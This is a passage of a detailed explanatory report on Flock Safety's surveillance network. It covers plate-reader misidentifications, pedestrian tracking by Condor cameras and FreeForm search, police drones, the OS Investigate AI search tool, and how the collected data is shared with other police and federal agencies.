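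Officers who read the plate themselves reliably catch a 7 that the software misread as a 2. They should also catch partial matches like the Range Rover's, if they treat the extra digits as a reason to doubt the alert. An O and a zero are harder to tell apart by eye. To catch that error, or a temporary plate with the same number as a permanent one, officers also need to compare the state, the plate type and the make of car.

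A wrong entry on the hot list passes this check because the plate on the car matches the entry, as it did in all 161 of the Los Angeles alerts. Calling the agency that made the entry can catch an out-of-date record if the agency's own files are current. A call would not have helped the driver in Cherry Hills Village, because the warrant was active and only the plate number on it was wrong. To catch that error, officers would have had to compare him with the person named in the warrant.

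Checking the plate would not have helped Elser or the man in San Diego either. Police had the right plate in her case and no plate in his, and in both cases they lacked evidence that the car had been involved in the crime. The Institute for Justice attributes about a third of the cases it analysed to machine errors, and the rest to people who entered wrong information or misinterpreted the data. If those proportions are typical, checking the plate carefully would prevent perhaps a third of wrongful stops, but few of the longest detentions.

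## Searching for people on foot, and the claim not to track people

Police can search Flock's records for people as well as vehicles by typing a description such as "male with tattoos". One of Flock's cameras also turns and zooms automatically to keep a walking person in view. Yet Flock has long maintained that its products "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals", according to The Next Web's *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (2026). Whether that is true depends on the product and on what "track" means.

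### The products that record pedestrians

Plate readers can incidentally photograph anyone on the pavement when a vehicle passes. BGR reports that they capture both drivers and pedestrians. In the interview *Creepy Reality Behind the License Plate Cameras in Your Town*, the security researcher Benn Jordan, who has gained access to some of the footage, said he had found pictures of himself in it.

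Flock's Condor video camera is designed to film people. According to 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*, it can automatically zoom in on people's faces as they walk past, or an operator can steer it by hand. The reporters saw this because Flock had left the feeds of at least 60 Condors open to anyone on the internet. Schneier on Security's *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* reprints their account of one camera zooming in on a woman walking her dog near Atlanta and another following a man through a department store's car park in Bakersfield, California.

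Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* describes a Condor setting called Guardian mode that zooms in on both people and vehicles, so 404 Media's statement that Condors track "people, not vehicles" is a little too narrow.

Condors can also alert the customer when somebody comes into view. Flock markets this people detection to private customers as well as police, according to BGR. A car dealer, for example, might want to know that someone is on the lot at three in the morning. For that, the software only has to detect a person, without identifying them or tracing where they came from.

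FreeForm lets police search stored footage for people by description. These searches are limited to video, but FreeForm's other searches are not, although Jalopnik calls it a feature of the Condor cameras. Some of Flock's drones can also follow a person.

### Detecting, following and matching a person

Flock has not published the methods behind Condor or FreeForm, but systems of this kind generally have to solve three separate problems.

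**Person detection** finds the people in a single image and draws a box around each one, as the software also does for vehicles. The software learns to do this from pictures that humans have labelled. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reports that Flock has used workers in the Philippines to classify footage, and that their training material covered images of people as well as vehicles. Detection is enough for an alert, but it treats every image separately. If a man appears in 100 frames, the detector produces 100 boxes, and nothing links them to the same man.

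**Tracking within one camera** joins those boxes together. A common method compares each box with the boxes in the previous frame and links the ones that overlap most. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}$$

Suppose a pedestrian's box is 50 pixels wide, and she moves 10 pixels to the side between frames. The two boxes share a strip 40 pixels wide and together cover 60, so the score is 40/60, or about 0.67. The box of another pedestrian 100 pixels away scores 0, so the software links the two overlapping boxes. If she disappears behind a bus, the software can use her earlier speed to estimate where she should reappear. It may still lose her, or confuse her with someone who crosses her path.

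A moving camera must also turn to keep the box near the middle of the picture, zoom until the person is large enough, and correct for its own movement when it compares frames. A single moving lens can follow only one person or group at a time. The software can do all this without identifying the person, and the track ends when she walks out of range.

**Matching across cameras** means trying to find the same person on another camera. The boxes around her no longer overlap, so the software has to rely on her appearance. It can compare stored images with a picture or a written description, probably using embeddings as in vehicle searches. FreeForm searches by written description and returns the sightings that fit. The officer then has to judge which ones show the same person and put them in chronological order.

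404 Media's reporters watched a Condor camera automatically track a man on rollerblades, who then appeared on a second camera. But the reporters connected the two feeds themselves, by eye.

### What police have searched for

Flock's audit logs record who ran each search, what they searched for, when, and the reason they gave. Released logs are the best evidence of how police use the people search. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, published on 16 July 2026, found that police departments had searched for specific people at least hundreds of times. One search was for a "person on skateboard". Others described a heavily built man in a black and white hat, and a person in a construction hat and an orange vest.

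"At least hundreds" is a minimum, because the reporters could only count searches in the data they had. It is also small compared with the use of the whole network, which has 140,000 active users a month. The review shows that police in several places do use the people search, but not how common that is.

The descriptions also don't show why the officers were searching. The skateboarder may have been a suspect, a witness or a missing child. The description of the construction worker would fit almost everyone on a building site, so that search can't have been much use unless the officer already had a place and time in mind.

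*Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 10 September 2026) reported that police had used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. The article's summary refers to 1,200 camera logs, but the line under its headline refers to 1,200 cameras. The figure more likely counts log entries, since a search can cover many cameras and the same camera can appear in many searches.

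The loitering searches are troubling for a different reason than the clothing searches. Loitering usually means staying in a public place without an obvious purpose, and an officer investigating it may have no victim or complaint. The 1,200 entries include people in cars, so they don't belong in 404 Media's count of searches for people on foot.

Flock's training videos show police tracking suspects "from location to location to location", according to an InvestigateTV report summarised on 15 June in KWQC's *Flock says its cameras don't track people* (2026). The videos are good evidence of how Flock expects police to use the system, because the company made them. They are weaker evidence about pedestrians, because it is unclear from the summary whether the suspects were walking or driving.

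### Searches by race and politics

Some searches mention race. Jalopnik quotes one from 404 Media's data for a "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair, black shorts", which also listed the colours of her shoes. Flock said in September 2026 that "searches related to race, skin tone, or ethnicity are blocked", and Jalopnik reported a similar denial in July.

The log entry shows what the officer typed, but not whether the software returned anything. The block may have stopped the search while the log kept the words, the officer may have searched before Flock introduced the block, or the block may have failed. A filter can't reject every search containing "white", because officers need the word to describe shirts and vans, so the software has to determine what it refers to in each search.

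Even a filter that worked perfectly would allow many indirect searches. An officer could search for hair, head coverings or other clothing as a proxy for race or religion, or pick people by skin colour from the results without ever typing a racial term.

404 Media found that some of the searches for people referred to signs of their political affiliation. In September 2026 it reported that Flock itself had run similar searches. "Flock City PD", a fake police department that the company owned, had searched real cameras for "Star of David" and "white truck with a trump sticker", apparently to demonstrate what police should not search for. The cameras were recording real people who had no part in the demonstration.

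In *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, the independent website Have I Been Flocked, which collects released audit logs, describes a similar case. In the logs of the Dunwoody police department in Georgia, it found 606 searches over five months by an account called "Flock Intelligence", many of them aimed at political expression. The department had blacked out every field that would identify the operator, so the purpose of these searches is unknown.

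An officer can also learn about someone's politics without searching for a slogan or symbol. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* reports on a Flock webinar about watching protests. If an officer searches footage of a demonstration for "man in a red jacket", the result shows that the man was there, and no filter on search terms would prevent that.

### What Flock has said about its cameras

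The wording of Flock's denials varies in ways that matter. On 22 May 2026, Flock Safety published a page, later dated 13 August, about what its cameras capture. It wrote that the cameras "are not designed to search for people, scan faces, or track individuals". On the same page, it described them as "designed to focus on vehicles in public view" and claimed that they "focus on vehicles, not people".

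The page also defines a Flock camera as "a license plate reader camera". Under that definition, none of these sentences applies to Condor, another camera that Flock makes. But a resident who reads that "Flock cameras" are not designed to track individuals would reasonably assume that this includes Condor.

The company's other denial, in BGR's article, is that its "ALPR system does not recognize faces or identify people". This claim is narrower and easier to defend because it covers only the ALPR system and does not mention tracking.

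In September, Langley wrote a letter to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, and Senator Josh Hawley read from it at a hearing on the 23rd. *How do you solve a problem like Flock?* (Crimmins, 2026) reports that the letter acknowledged it is "possible to search for humans in images taken by Flock cameras". Flock was already advertising people searches on its FreeForm page, so this can't quite have been the company's first admission, as Crimmins calls it. But the letter did contradict the plain reading of the May page, which was still online.

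Flock then narrowed Langley's wording. It told Crimmins that users can search for "the presence of people" only in images from cameras that are not plate readers, and that these searches rely on visible details such as shirt colour or glasses, not "a biometric template".

### Four meanings of tracking

The table shows whether Flock's claim that it does not track people holds for each product, under four meanings of "track." "Holds" means the evidence supports the claim.

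| Product | Recognising a face | Knowing a name | Following a body across cameras | Inferring movements from a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate readers | Holds | Holds until police look up the plate | Mostly holds | Fails |
| Condor cameras | Holds, but they film faces close up | Holds | Fails within one camera; needs a search or an operator for the next | Fails if police search the video for the car |
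| People-detection alerts | Holds | Holds | Holds | Does not apply |
| FreeForm | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |

**Recognising a face.** Face recognition software turns a face into a biometric template, a set of measurements that it can compare with other faces. Flock denies doing this. 404 Media reports that another surveillance company has offered police face recognition on Flock's cameras to "close the gap" left by Flock's refusal to provide it. The offer gives Flock's denial some support, since the other company would have little to sell if Flock already provided face recognition.

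A search for a grey shirt stops working when the wearer changes clothes, while a face template can identify someone for years. But Condor's close-ups of faces could be suitable for someone else's face recognition software, so Flock's policy protects people only as long as the pictures stay inside systems that follow it.

None of the evidence suggests that Condor or FreeForm supplies the name of a stranger seen on video, but police can look up the registered owner of a license plate. *The Growing Surveillance Network in the USA*, an article by the research firm IPVM, argues that every plate read is therefore a record tied to a specific person. That is a slight overstatement, since the owner may have lent the car to someone else, but it is true of most private cars most of the time.

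Flock has been making it easier to identify a person from a licence plate. The ACLU of South Dakota quotes the company's promise that a planned link to commercial data brokers would let police "jump from LPR to person" (LPR stands for licence plate reader). The Next Web describes OS Investigate, a tool still in testing that can attach names, addresses, relatives and phone numbers to a plate. Flock's claim not to track people is therefore true only of the camera, not of the wider system.

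Whether the system identifies people by name may not matter much. An officer who follows a former girlfriend already knows who she is and needs the system only to find out where she has been.

Flock's claim not to track people is weakest when police use its tools together to follow someone across cameras. Condor automatically follows a person while she is in view, and FreeForm can then search other cameras for someone who looks like her. An officer has to connect the sightings, but the result is still a record of where a particular person walked. This probably works best over a few hours, before people change their clothes.

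An officer who searches for a person with FreeForm learns that person's route from the images. This is true even if, as Flock could answer, the software finds images that match a description and does not follow anyone.

If tracking people includes inferring their movements from their cars, then plate readers track people even if they never store a picture of a person. SlashGear reports that cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, logged one driver's car 526 times in four months, or about four times a day. Anyone with those records could probably tell when he left home and which way he usually drove.

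When Flock writes for police, it presents finding people through their cars as a benefit. IPVM quotes a company FAQ in which Flock says detectives can "pinpoint the suspect's last known location", and a blog post in which it says agencies can "monitor the vehicle movements of suspected offenders".

OS Investigate would go further by letting police search for patterns of movement. The Next Web, citing Wired's reporting, reports that 14 of the tool's ready-made prompts need no plate, name or physical description. An officer enters a place, a period and a pattern of behaviour, and the tool returns people or vehicles that fit. Noel Pichardo, a former police officer who reviewed the software, said it showed that Flock "literally tracks people". Flock replied that the tool is separate from its plate reader product and may change before wider release.

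### How well the distinction between cameras holds up

Flock's best reply is that its critics have confused two kinds of camera. If a city buys only plate readers, the system looks for vehicles, and police can't use FreeForm to find a pedestrian in the images. A city needs video cameras to search for people, and that search covers only what any passer-by could have seen. Paris Lewbel, a Flock spokesperson, told Crimmins that the company had demonstrated the people search to Senator Hawley's staff and explained this difference, which suggests that Flock wasn't trying to hide the feature.

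Flock's own statements weaken its distinction between the two kinds of camera. 404 Media's *Flock's CEO Says Its ALPRs Don't Do Video* lists several times the company promoted live video from its plate readers. In 2025 Langley told Forbes that police could "open up the five nearest cameras in real time". 404 Media concluded that he was either playing down what the cameras can do or had withdrawn a major feature without telling anyone. If plate readers do supply video, Flock's own decision may be all that stops it from making that video searchable for people.

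*Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reported that hackers tore down a Flock camera from above a road and copied nearly all of its data, which showed how the cameras track both vehicles and people. Crimmins cites that reporting for the finding that Flock cameras "explicitly" detect people. The device held 27,321 video clips and 1.6 million images, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026). These files cast doubt on the ZDNET report, cited above, that roadside units do not keep records.

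The camera's position above a road suggests that it was a plate reader. If it was, Flock might have had an innocent reason for detecting pedestrians, such as ignoring them or removing them from its images. Detecting people is also only the first of the three steps, and the copied software is not evidence that police can search plate reader images for a person. Even so, detecting people on a plate reader is hard to reconcile with the company's description of these devices: "they focus on vehicles, not people."

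Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told 404 Media that towns had fallen for a "classic bait-and-switch", because Flock had pitched them a tool for finding stolen cars and missing children. This criticism is fair where a town bought plate readers and Flock later added functions to them, but less fair where a town chose to buy Condors, which Flock openly advertises as able to zoom in on people.

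### Reach and accuracy

A search for a person covers far fewer cameras than a search for a vehicle can. 404 Media found that people searches sometimes cover "many hundreds of cameras at once", while Have I Been Flocked found log entries for network searches that covered 257,806 devices. Flock claimed only 120,000 cameras in August 2026, so the larger number probably includes other equipment or counts some cameras more than once. Even if only a third of those devices were separate cameras, the widest network searches would still cover about a hundred times as many cameras as the people searches 404 Media described.

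Police therefore can't follow a pedestrian across the country as they can a car. They may be able to follow someone on foot across a town centre or shopping district that has enough Condors.

Adding cameras also helps less in a search for a person than in a search for a vehicle. A full plate number belongs to one vehicle, so a wider search returns mostly more sightings of that vehicle, whereas a description of clothes fits many people. Suppose 300 video cameras each record 400 pedestrians a day, and one sighting in 200 shows a man in a black T-shirt and shorts. Even if the software made no mistakes, a search of the whole day would return 600 sightings, of which perhaps three would show the right man. If the officer searched only the ten nearest cameras for one hour, with 40 pedestrians at each, about two sightings would fit by chance.

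Nobody outside Flock knows how often the software makes mistakes. No published test shows how often FreeForm puts the right person among its top results, how much its accuracy drops at night, in rain or in a crowd, or whether it works equally well for people of different skin tones. The academic tests of searches by written description involved vehicles and a different model, so their low scores are only weak evidence that FreeForm does poorly at finding people.

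A wrong match of a pedestrian is also harder to catch than a misread plate. An officer who stops a car can check its plate against the alert, but one who stops a man in a black T-shirt can compare only the T-shirt, unless the video also shows his face clearly.

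## Drones and the software that joins the records together

Flock's drones can follow a person or car from the air, beyond the view of any fixed camera. The company's software links camera records to police files and commercial databases, so an officer who starts with a picture of a car can find the driver's name, address and relatives.

### From an alert to live video

Under the Drone as First Responder programme, drones sit in docks, usually on the roofs of police or fire stations. According to Flock Safety's *Flock DFR*, police can send one to the coordinates of an emergency call, a hot list alert or a detected gunshot. An operator can also launch one manually.

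A product called Flock911 transcribes emergency callers' words in real time. The drone pilot reads the transcript and clicks once to send the drone to the caller's GPS position, according to Firehouse's *Flock 911 Aerodome Prompts Drone Launches During 9-1-1 Calls*. The drone can be in the air before the caller hangs up.

An officer or dispatcher can also launch a drone with one button when a camera detects a stolen car's plate, according to Axios' *A police drone might respond to your next 911 call* (2024). Flock's newer drone, Alpha, can launch automatically in response to a camera alert, according to Perry in *Up close*, an article that Flock sponsored.

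The drone streams live video to officers in the field, dispatchers and the department's real-time crime centre, where analysts watch incoming feeds. Alpha can also follow a vehicle from the air. The pilot doesn't need to be nearby. Keith Kauffman, who directs Flock's drone strategy, told Karp that one person can run several drones in different places (*Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*, 2026).

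Police have good reasons to want drones. A drone that keeps a fleeing car in sight lets police call off a dangerous chase. Langley described a call near Dallas about a man who seemed to have a gun at a petrol station. According to TechSpot, the drone arrived in under a minute and showed that he was holding a lighter. Flock claims that drones resolve 20% of calls without an officer attending.

### What the company claims for its drones

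According to Flock Safety (2025), Alpha can fly at up to 60 mph, read a plate from 2,000 feet away, and relaunch in under 90 seconds. Flock's drones also carry thermal and night-vision cameras. Langley said Alpha can stay at a scene for 20 to 30 minutes. These figures all come from the company, not from independent tests.

Flock says its drones have an operating radius of four miles and an average response time of 86 seconds. A drone flying at 60 mph covers only about 1.4 miles in that time. If calls came evenly from the whole four-mile circle, the average flight would be about 2.7 miles and take 160 seconds. The 86-second average could be right if most calls come from near a dock, but a town with one dock shouldn't expect responses that fast across the whole circle.

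If Flock's figure is right, Alpha could read a plate more than a third of a mile away along the ground while flying at 400 feet, the height TechSpot gives for these drones. Someone in the car would probably not notice the drone.

Flock's drones can zoom in on one car's plate, and they can also automatically log every plate in view. Rahul Sidhu, a Flock vice president, told potential customers that the drones "are flying LPR cameras as well", according to the EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation). The EFF found that not every Flock drone was running the automatic logging feature, and warned that some local officials may approve a drone without realising that it can also serve as a plate reader.

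In February 2026 Flock had drone contracts with 85 police departments. By August it had more than 200 drone customers, though that figure includes private companies. Langley called drones "probably our fastest growing business right now", according to TechRadar.

### What the drone records on the way

In response to fears of aerial surveillance, Flock says the drone's camera points at the horizon until the drone reaches the scene. Flock Safety's *Fort Worth Police Launch Flock Drone as First Responder Program* (2026) says that flights therefore "do not scan neighborhoods along the way". Karp, however, reports that first-responder drones record throughout their flights.

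Both statements can be true, because a camera aimed at the horizon still records some of the ground. Suppose a drone is flying at 400 feet with a lens that covers 40 degrees from top to bottom. The view extends 20 degrees below the horizon, so it includes the ground from about 1,100 feet ahead and beyond. At such a wide setting, people and plates would probably be too small to identify. Aiming at the horizon therefore does protect residents, but only while the operator or the software keeps the camera there.

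The most detailed public drone rules are in a draft policy for Berkeley, California. In *Public Safety Technology*, city manager Buddenhagen (2026) proposed programming the drones' cameras to face the horizon "while in transit to a call for service", which doesn't cover the flight back. The draft also banned facial recognition and random surveillance, and barred operators from intentionally recording homes and yards without a warrant or an emergency. The city council later rejected the drones, according to KTVU's *Berkeley renews Flock but blocks significant expansion of network*.

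Flock told TechSpot that its drones fly only in response to calls for service, but at least one customer has described a broader purpose. Axios' *Fulton sheriff's office deploys drone to patrol for contraband* (2026) reports that the sheriff's office in Fulton County, Georgia, uses a Flock drone to secure its jail and keep out contraband.

### How long the footage lasts and who sees it

Flock Safety says its usual 30-day retention period also applies to drone video by default. The planned cut to seven days is for plate readers, and there is no evidence that it covers drones.

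Limits on how long police can keep drone data vary by place. Denver's pilot contract set a limit of 30 days for audio, video and other data, according to the Glendale Cherry Creek Chronicle's *They Can Capture Audio, Video Images*. Minnesota law requires police to delete drone video within seven days unless it is part of an active investigation. Berkeley's draft rules allowed 60 days for footage with no value as evidence. The city also planned to store footage with Axon, a competitor of Flock, so a limit in Flock's software would not necessarily have applied to it.

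Flock Safety's *Law Enforcement Drone Policy* (2025) lets each agency decide who may see the recordings. The Berkeley draft would have allowed only authorised staff with a legitimate need to view them, and other police agencies would have had to request access case by case.

The public usually gets much less information. Flock offers a dashboard that shows where a drone flew and which call it answered, but not what its camera recorded. In Chula Vista, California, which started the country's first such programme in 2018, a newspaper publisher sued after the city refused to give him drone footage. The trial court agreed with the city that the footage was exempt from the public records law, but an appeals court overturned that ruling, Karp reports. Denver's contract makes recorded images subject to the state's open records law.

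Drones can also see into back gardens and through windows, and courts have not settled when police need a warrant for that.

### Raven and the sounds it listens for

Raven, the roadside microphone unit, records in five-second clips, and its software checks them for gunfire. When it detects a shot, it estimates the location and alerts police, who can then send a drone.

Flock has claimed 90% accuracy for Raven. In San Jose, California, city data from February 2023 showed that 50% of its alerts were confirmed gunfire and 34% were confirmed false alarms. In July 2023, after Flock recalibrated the sensors, 81% were confirmed gunfire and 7% were confirmed false alarms. The other 12% were not confirmed either way, so the share that were real gunfire could have been anywhere from 81% to 93%. These percentages don't measure how many real gunshots Raven missed.

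In October 2025 Flock announced that Raven, its gunshot detector, would also listen for "human distress". Its advertisements showed police receiving an alert after a device picked up screaming. Many people objected to the feature, which Flock dropped in July 2026.

### One screen for the feeds, one search for the files

FlockOS puts the live feeds on one screen. In Berkeley, Buddenhagen wanted to build a real-time information centre around it. During an emergency call, the centre would have let an analyst send a drone, open nearby plate readers and video cameras, and check private cameras whose owners had agreed to share them. According to the proposal, a single system is also easier to oversee because it has one set of access logs.

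Berkeley's civilian oversight board, the Police Accountability Board, was less confident. In its *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), the board pointed out that one company's system could identify a car by its plate, pull up video of the surrounding area and send a drone after the car. The city had assessed each product separately, but as far as the board knew, nobody had assessed them together. The objection is strong because a rule written for one camera may not cover what police can learn by using it with the others.

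FlockOS mainly shows what is happening now, while Nova searches records police already have. For Berkeley, Nova would have combined dispatch records, case records and digital evidence with "open-source intelligence", or information from public sources. Flock Safety says Nova can also search third-party data. In 2025 the company considered including personal information from data breaches, but dropped the idea after 404 Media reported on it.

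Police have long been able to look up many of these records separately. Joining them saves time, but it also lets a single search return more sensitive information. The ACLU (2026) has warned about this as Flock, Axon and Motorola try to become "operating systems" for police departments. Police files cover many people officers investigated but never charged, and their families, neighbours and friends.

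### The leaked prompts

OS Investigate adds an AI assistant to these records. Langley introduced it in October 2025 under the name Nightshift. In his example, an investigator looking into armoured truck robberies could search every camera in the city, identify cars that had tailed the trucks, check for earlier arrests and notify someone, "all in under a minute".

In August 2026 Wired published a much fuller account. Its reporters reconstructed the tool's prompts, search forms and workflows from files they found exposed through Flock's own login pages. According to The Next Web, the files did not reveal the instructions given to the AI model or the checks on Flock's servers. They are therefore good evidence of the searches Flock designed, but not of how well those searches work or whether the servers block some of them.

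The tool came with 69 ready-made prompts, which officers could edit before running, according to Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. Nineteen focused on patterns of behaviour. One looked for possible witnesses by finding the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days, at a chosen time of day. Another found vehicles that had visited three or more shops in three days. The system filtered out buses, lorries, trailers and business vans, which left mostly private cars.

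Another prompt started with people instead of vehicles. It was used to find everyone arrested more than twice in two years, map their homes and order a "workup" on three of them. Flock describes a workup as a "one-command background check". It can list a person's name, date of birth, vehicles, police records, contact details, relatives and online accounts.

The form asked officers for a search reason, but apparently didn't require it to be of any particular length or contain any particular details.

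Flock replied that it was still testing OS Investigate with a small group of police agencies. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* notes that the company did not dispute the capabilities Wired described. Flock also said the tool helps investigators use information "their agencies already have access to". That may be true of each individual record, but Langley pitched the tool as doing in a minute what takes crime analysts days, and those days of work had limited how many people police could look into.

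### From an unknown car to a named family

Suppose an officer looking for witnesses to a burglary runs the neighbourhood prompt for 7 to 9 a.m. over the past 14 days. This example is invented, but each step uses a function that Wired described.

1. The tool ranks the private cars that the cameras recorded most often. A grey hatchback appears on ten of the 14 mornings. So far the officer has only a car and a place.
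2. The stored reads include the hatchback's plate number.
3. The tool matches the plate to an identity database and returns a name, Anna Reed, with a home address in another part of town.
4. The officer orders a workup. It adds her date of birth, phone number, online accounts and a second car, and names her mother and her former husband as relatives.
5. A search of police files shows that she called 911 about a domestic dispute two years ago.

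Reed is a carer who visits an elderly client every morning. She may have seen the burglar, so the first three steps could help solve the crime. The officer needed only her name and phone number to ask what she saw, but also learned about her family and an old emergency call. The search would have returned the same information if there had been no burglary.

The result could also be wrong. If the registered owner is the regular driver for 80% of cars, and the database has the current address for 90% of owners, the tool gives the right person and address 72% of the time, assuming the two are independent. In the other 28% of cases, police may contact someone who was never there or go to the wrong house.

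### When a pattern becomes a reason for suspicion

The ACLU had objected to this kind of search a year before the leak. In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, Stanley (2025) argued that Flock had gone from helping police investigate suspects to generating suspicion itself. His main example was Multi-State Insights, which alerts police when "suspect vehicles" have appeared in more than one state. He also criticised Convoy Search, which finds vehicles that often appear together and so can reveal who associates with whom.

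The first example is weaker support for Stanley's argument than it looks, because Flock's announcement didn't explain how a vehicle becomes "suspect". If the feature covers only cars that police are already looking for, it adds information about known suspects rather than identifying new ones. The OS Investigate prompts support the argument better, since some of them begin without a suspect.

Stanley also asked whether any movement pattern is typical of criminals without fitting far more innocent people. For the shop prompt, suppose a town's cameras record 50,000 private cars in three days, and ten belong to shoplifting gangs. If the pattern fits those ten and 2% of the others, the search returns about 1,010 cars, and 99% of them belong to innocent people.

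Such a list could still help an officer who has other evidence, like a description of the getaway car. A security researcher who worked on the reconstruction and goes by the pseudonym Buchodi said the tool could flag "a lot of innocent activities" but might also be quite useful to investigators. A serving police officer told Wired that the witness search made him "slightly uncomfortable", though he thought police needed every tool available.

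Chad Marlow, an ACLU lawyer, worried about the wording of the prompts. Telling an AI system to find criminal patterns assumes that there are some, so it invites a different answer from asking whether the system sees any. Marlow also saw no apparent limit on what officers could ask.

An officer could shorten the list of 1,010 cars by keeping only those whose owners have been arrested before. But an arrest is not a conviction, and police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods than in others. Stanley warned that software trained on arrest records could treat living in a heavily policed area as a sign of guilt. Filtering by arrest record could have a similar effect even if the software had no bias. It would also remove any shoplifter who had never been arrested.

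## Who can see the data

Officers can search only the records they have been given access to, but for many officers that includes far more than their own town's cameras. In San Jose, California, about 1,000 city employees have access to the plate reader records, and the city shares them with nearly 300 other Flock customers, according to a speaker quoted by Douglas and Schulz of West Virginia Public Broadcasting. Users searched the city's data nearly 2.5 million times, or 15,000 times a day, which implies a period of five or six months.

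A record can reach someone other than the customer who leases the camera in six ways.

| Route | Who switches it on | What becomes visible | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one sharing | The agency that leases the cameras | Its stored reads, to one chosen agency | Switching the setting off |
| Statewide or national lookup | Normally the agency | Its stored reads, to every participating agency | Opting out, or a state law against sharing |
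| Search on another agency's behalf | Any officer with access | Whatever that officer can search | Department rules and the officer's honesty |
| Private customer sharing with police | The association or business | Reads from its own cameras | Withdrawing permission |
| Access by Flock's staff | Flock | Depends on the job and the contract | Company policy and the contract |
| Legal demand | A court, or an agency with legal powers | Whatever Flock or the customer still stores | A successful challenge, or earlier deletion |

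### Sharing between police agencies

In one-to-one sharing, a department chooses another agency whose officers can search the department's cameras. National lookup lets participating agencies across the country search one another's cameras, and statewide lookup does the same within a state.

According to Have I Been Flocked's *Sharing is Caring?*, national sharing is generally said to be reciprocal, meaning that a department that wants to search everyone else's cameras has to let others search its own. A small town benefits greatly from this, since it might share ten cameras and gain access to tens of thousands.

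The town's audit log records which outside agencies searched its cameras and the reasons they gave, but the log can take a long time to check. At San Jose's rate of 15,000 searches a day, checking one day's entries at ten seconds each would take almost 42 hours.

Many Massachusetts police departments put their data into Flock's national system, where thousands of out-of-state police departments and some federal agencies could search it, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Flock gives law enforcement all over the country access to your location* (2025). In Virginia, the ACLU reports, outside agencies ran about 7 million searches, of which about 3,000 related to immigration, though such a count can include only searches whose stated reason reveals their purpose.

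Departments don't always know what they are sharing. In early 2026, police in Mountain View, California, discovered that Flock had turned on a nationwide setting without telling them. The setting had given access to federal agencies including the Air Force and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, according to a memo by Berkeley's police oversight board (City of Berkeley, 2026). If that account is right, a department that has left the setting off still has to check it and compare it with the log.

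### Agencies that searched without a contract

Some police forces have searched the network without leasing any cameras. *Arizona Law Enforcement Quietly Tapped Flock’s National Database Through No-Cost Deals* (Markovich, 2026) identified at least eight Arizona agencies that had searched Flock's records without a paid contract. Together they ran more than 110,000 searches over roughly four years.

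Markovich, a reporter at the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting, took the agencies' names from the logs on Have I Been Flocked, checked whether each had a camera contract, and asked those without one how they had got access. Some had free agreements with Flock, and others went through another agency. In some cases Flock had offered the access. The website has logs from only a fraction of the agencies that use the system, so the true number of searches is probably much higher than the logs show.

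Phoenix police accounted for more than 100,000 of the searches. The police chief signed a free agreement with Flock in June 2021 that never went before the city council. An estimated 200 or more officers used it, an average of up to 500 searches each. The department already had plate readers from Motorola and access to that company's national database.

A city spokesperson said Flock's cameras had helped solve murders and find missing people, and had identified suspects in the shooting of a police officer. Other departments said their own reviews had found no misuse. The searches may well have been legitimate, but the free agreements let them happen without the public vote that usually comes with a purchase. State senator Lauren Kuby called this a "massive loophole."

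Phoenix decided not to renew its agreement with Flock in the summer of 2026, but its officers kept searching the data for months after the agreement expired. The city blamed Flock for being slow to remove their access.

These findings suggest that the network is not strictly reciprocal, because an agency without Flock cameras has no Flock reads to share. A town that joined national lookup expecting reciprocal access was also opening its records to agencies that shared none of their own.

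### Searches by and for federal agencies

Federal agencies can search local records themselves or ask a local officer to do it. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, found both practices in Washington State. At least eight local agencies shared their networks directly with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025, which the report calls "front door" access. The Border Patrol also had "back door" access to networks whose owners had not explicitly authorized it.

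The report uses "side door" for searches that local officers ran for federal immigration agencies. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights also found that agencies' audit logs did not always match their access settings, so neither record is enough to show who had access.

Federal access is hardest to prevent when local police run searches for federal agents. If a federal agent phones a detective and asks where a car has been, the log records the detective's name and department. The agent appears only if the detective mentions them in the search reason. Switching off direct federal access doesn't prevent these searches.

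In May 2025, 404 Media reported on more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run at the request of federal authorities, as informal favours to them, or with a possible immigration purpose. The reporters identified the searches by the reasons officers had entered, such as "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). The total may therefore include searches that involved no federal agent, and it leaves out any with vaguer reasons, like "investigation".

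Denver's logs showed about 1,400 searches of the city's cameras for immigration enforcement. Denver limits its own cooperation with immigration authorities, but its policy does not bind the outside agencies that made these searches, which had access to its data through national lookup. Kaste (2025), reporting for NPR, warned that police in some "sanctuary" states, which restrict help with immigration enforcement, may have been sharing data illegally as federal searches increased.

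Flock itself had been running pilot programmes with Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, and Homeland Security Investigations, a division of ICE. The programmes became public in August 2025, and Flock halted them that month. Langley conceded that the company had communicated poorly about them and had not given federal users separate permissions in the system.

More agencies had access than the pilots suggested. 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network* describes a letter in which Senator Ron Wyden also names the Secret Service and the Navy's criminal investigators. According to the letter, Homeland Security Investigations ran nearly 200 searches, far fewer than the 4,000 by local police. This suggests that federal agents could get much of what they wanted without their own accounts. Wyden concluded that towns could best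 protect residents by removing the cameras.

The EFF analysed ten months of nationwide searches and found that more than 50 federal, state and local agencies had also run hundreds of searches in connection with protests. Some of the searches targeted known activist groups. The log entries don't prove that every search was improper, since police may have been investigating a crime at a demonstration.

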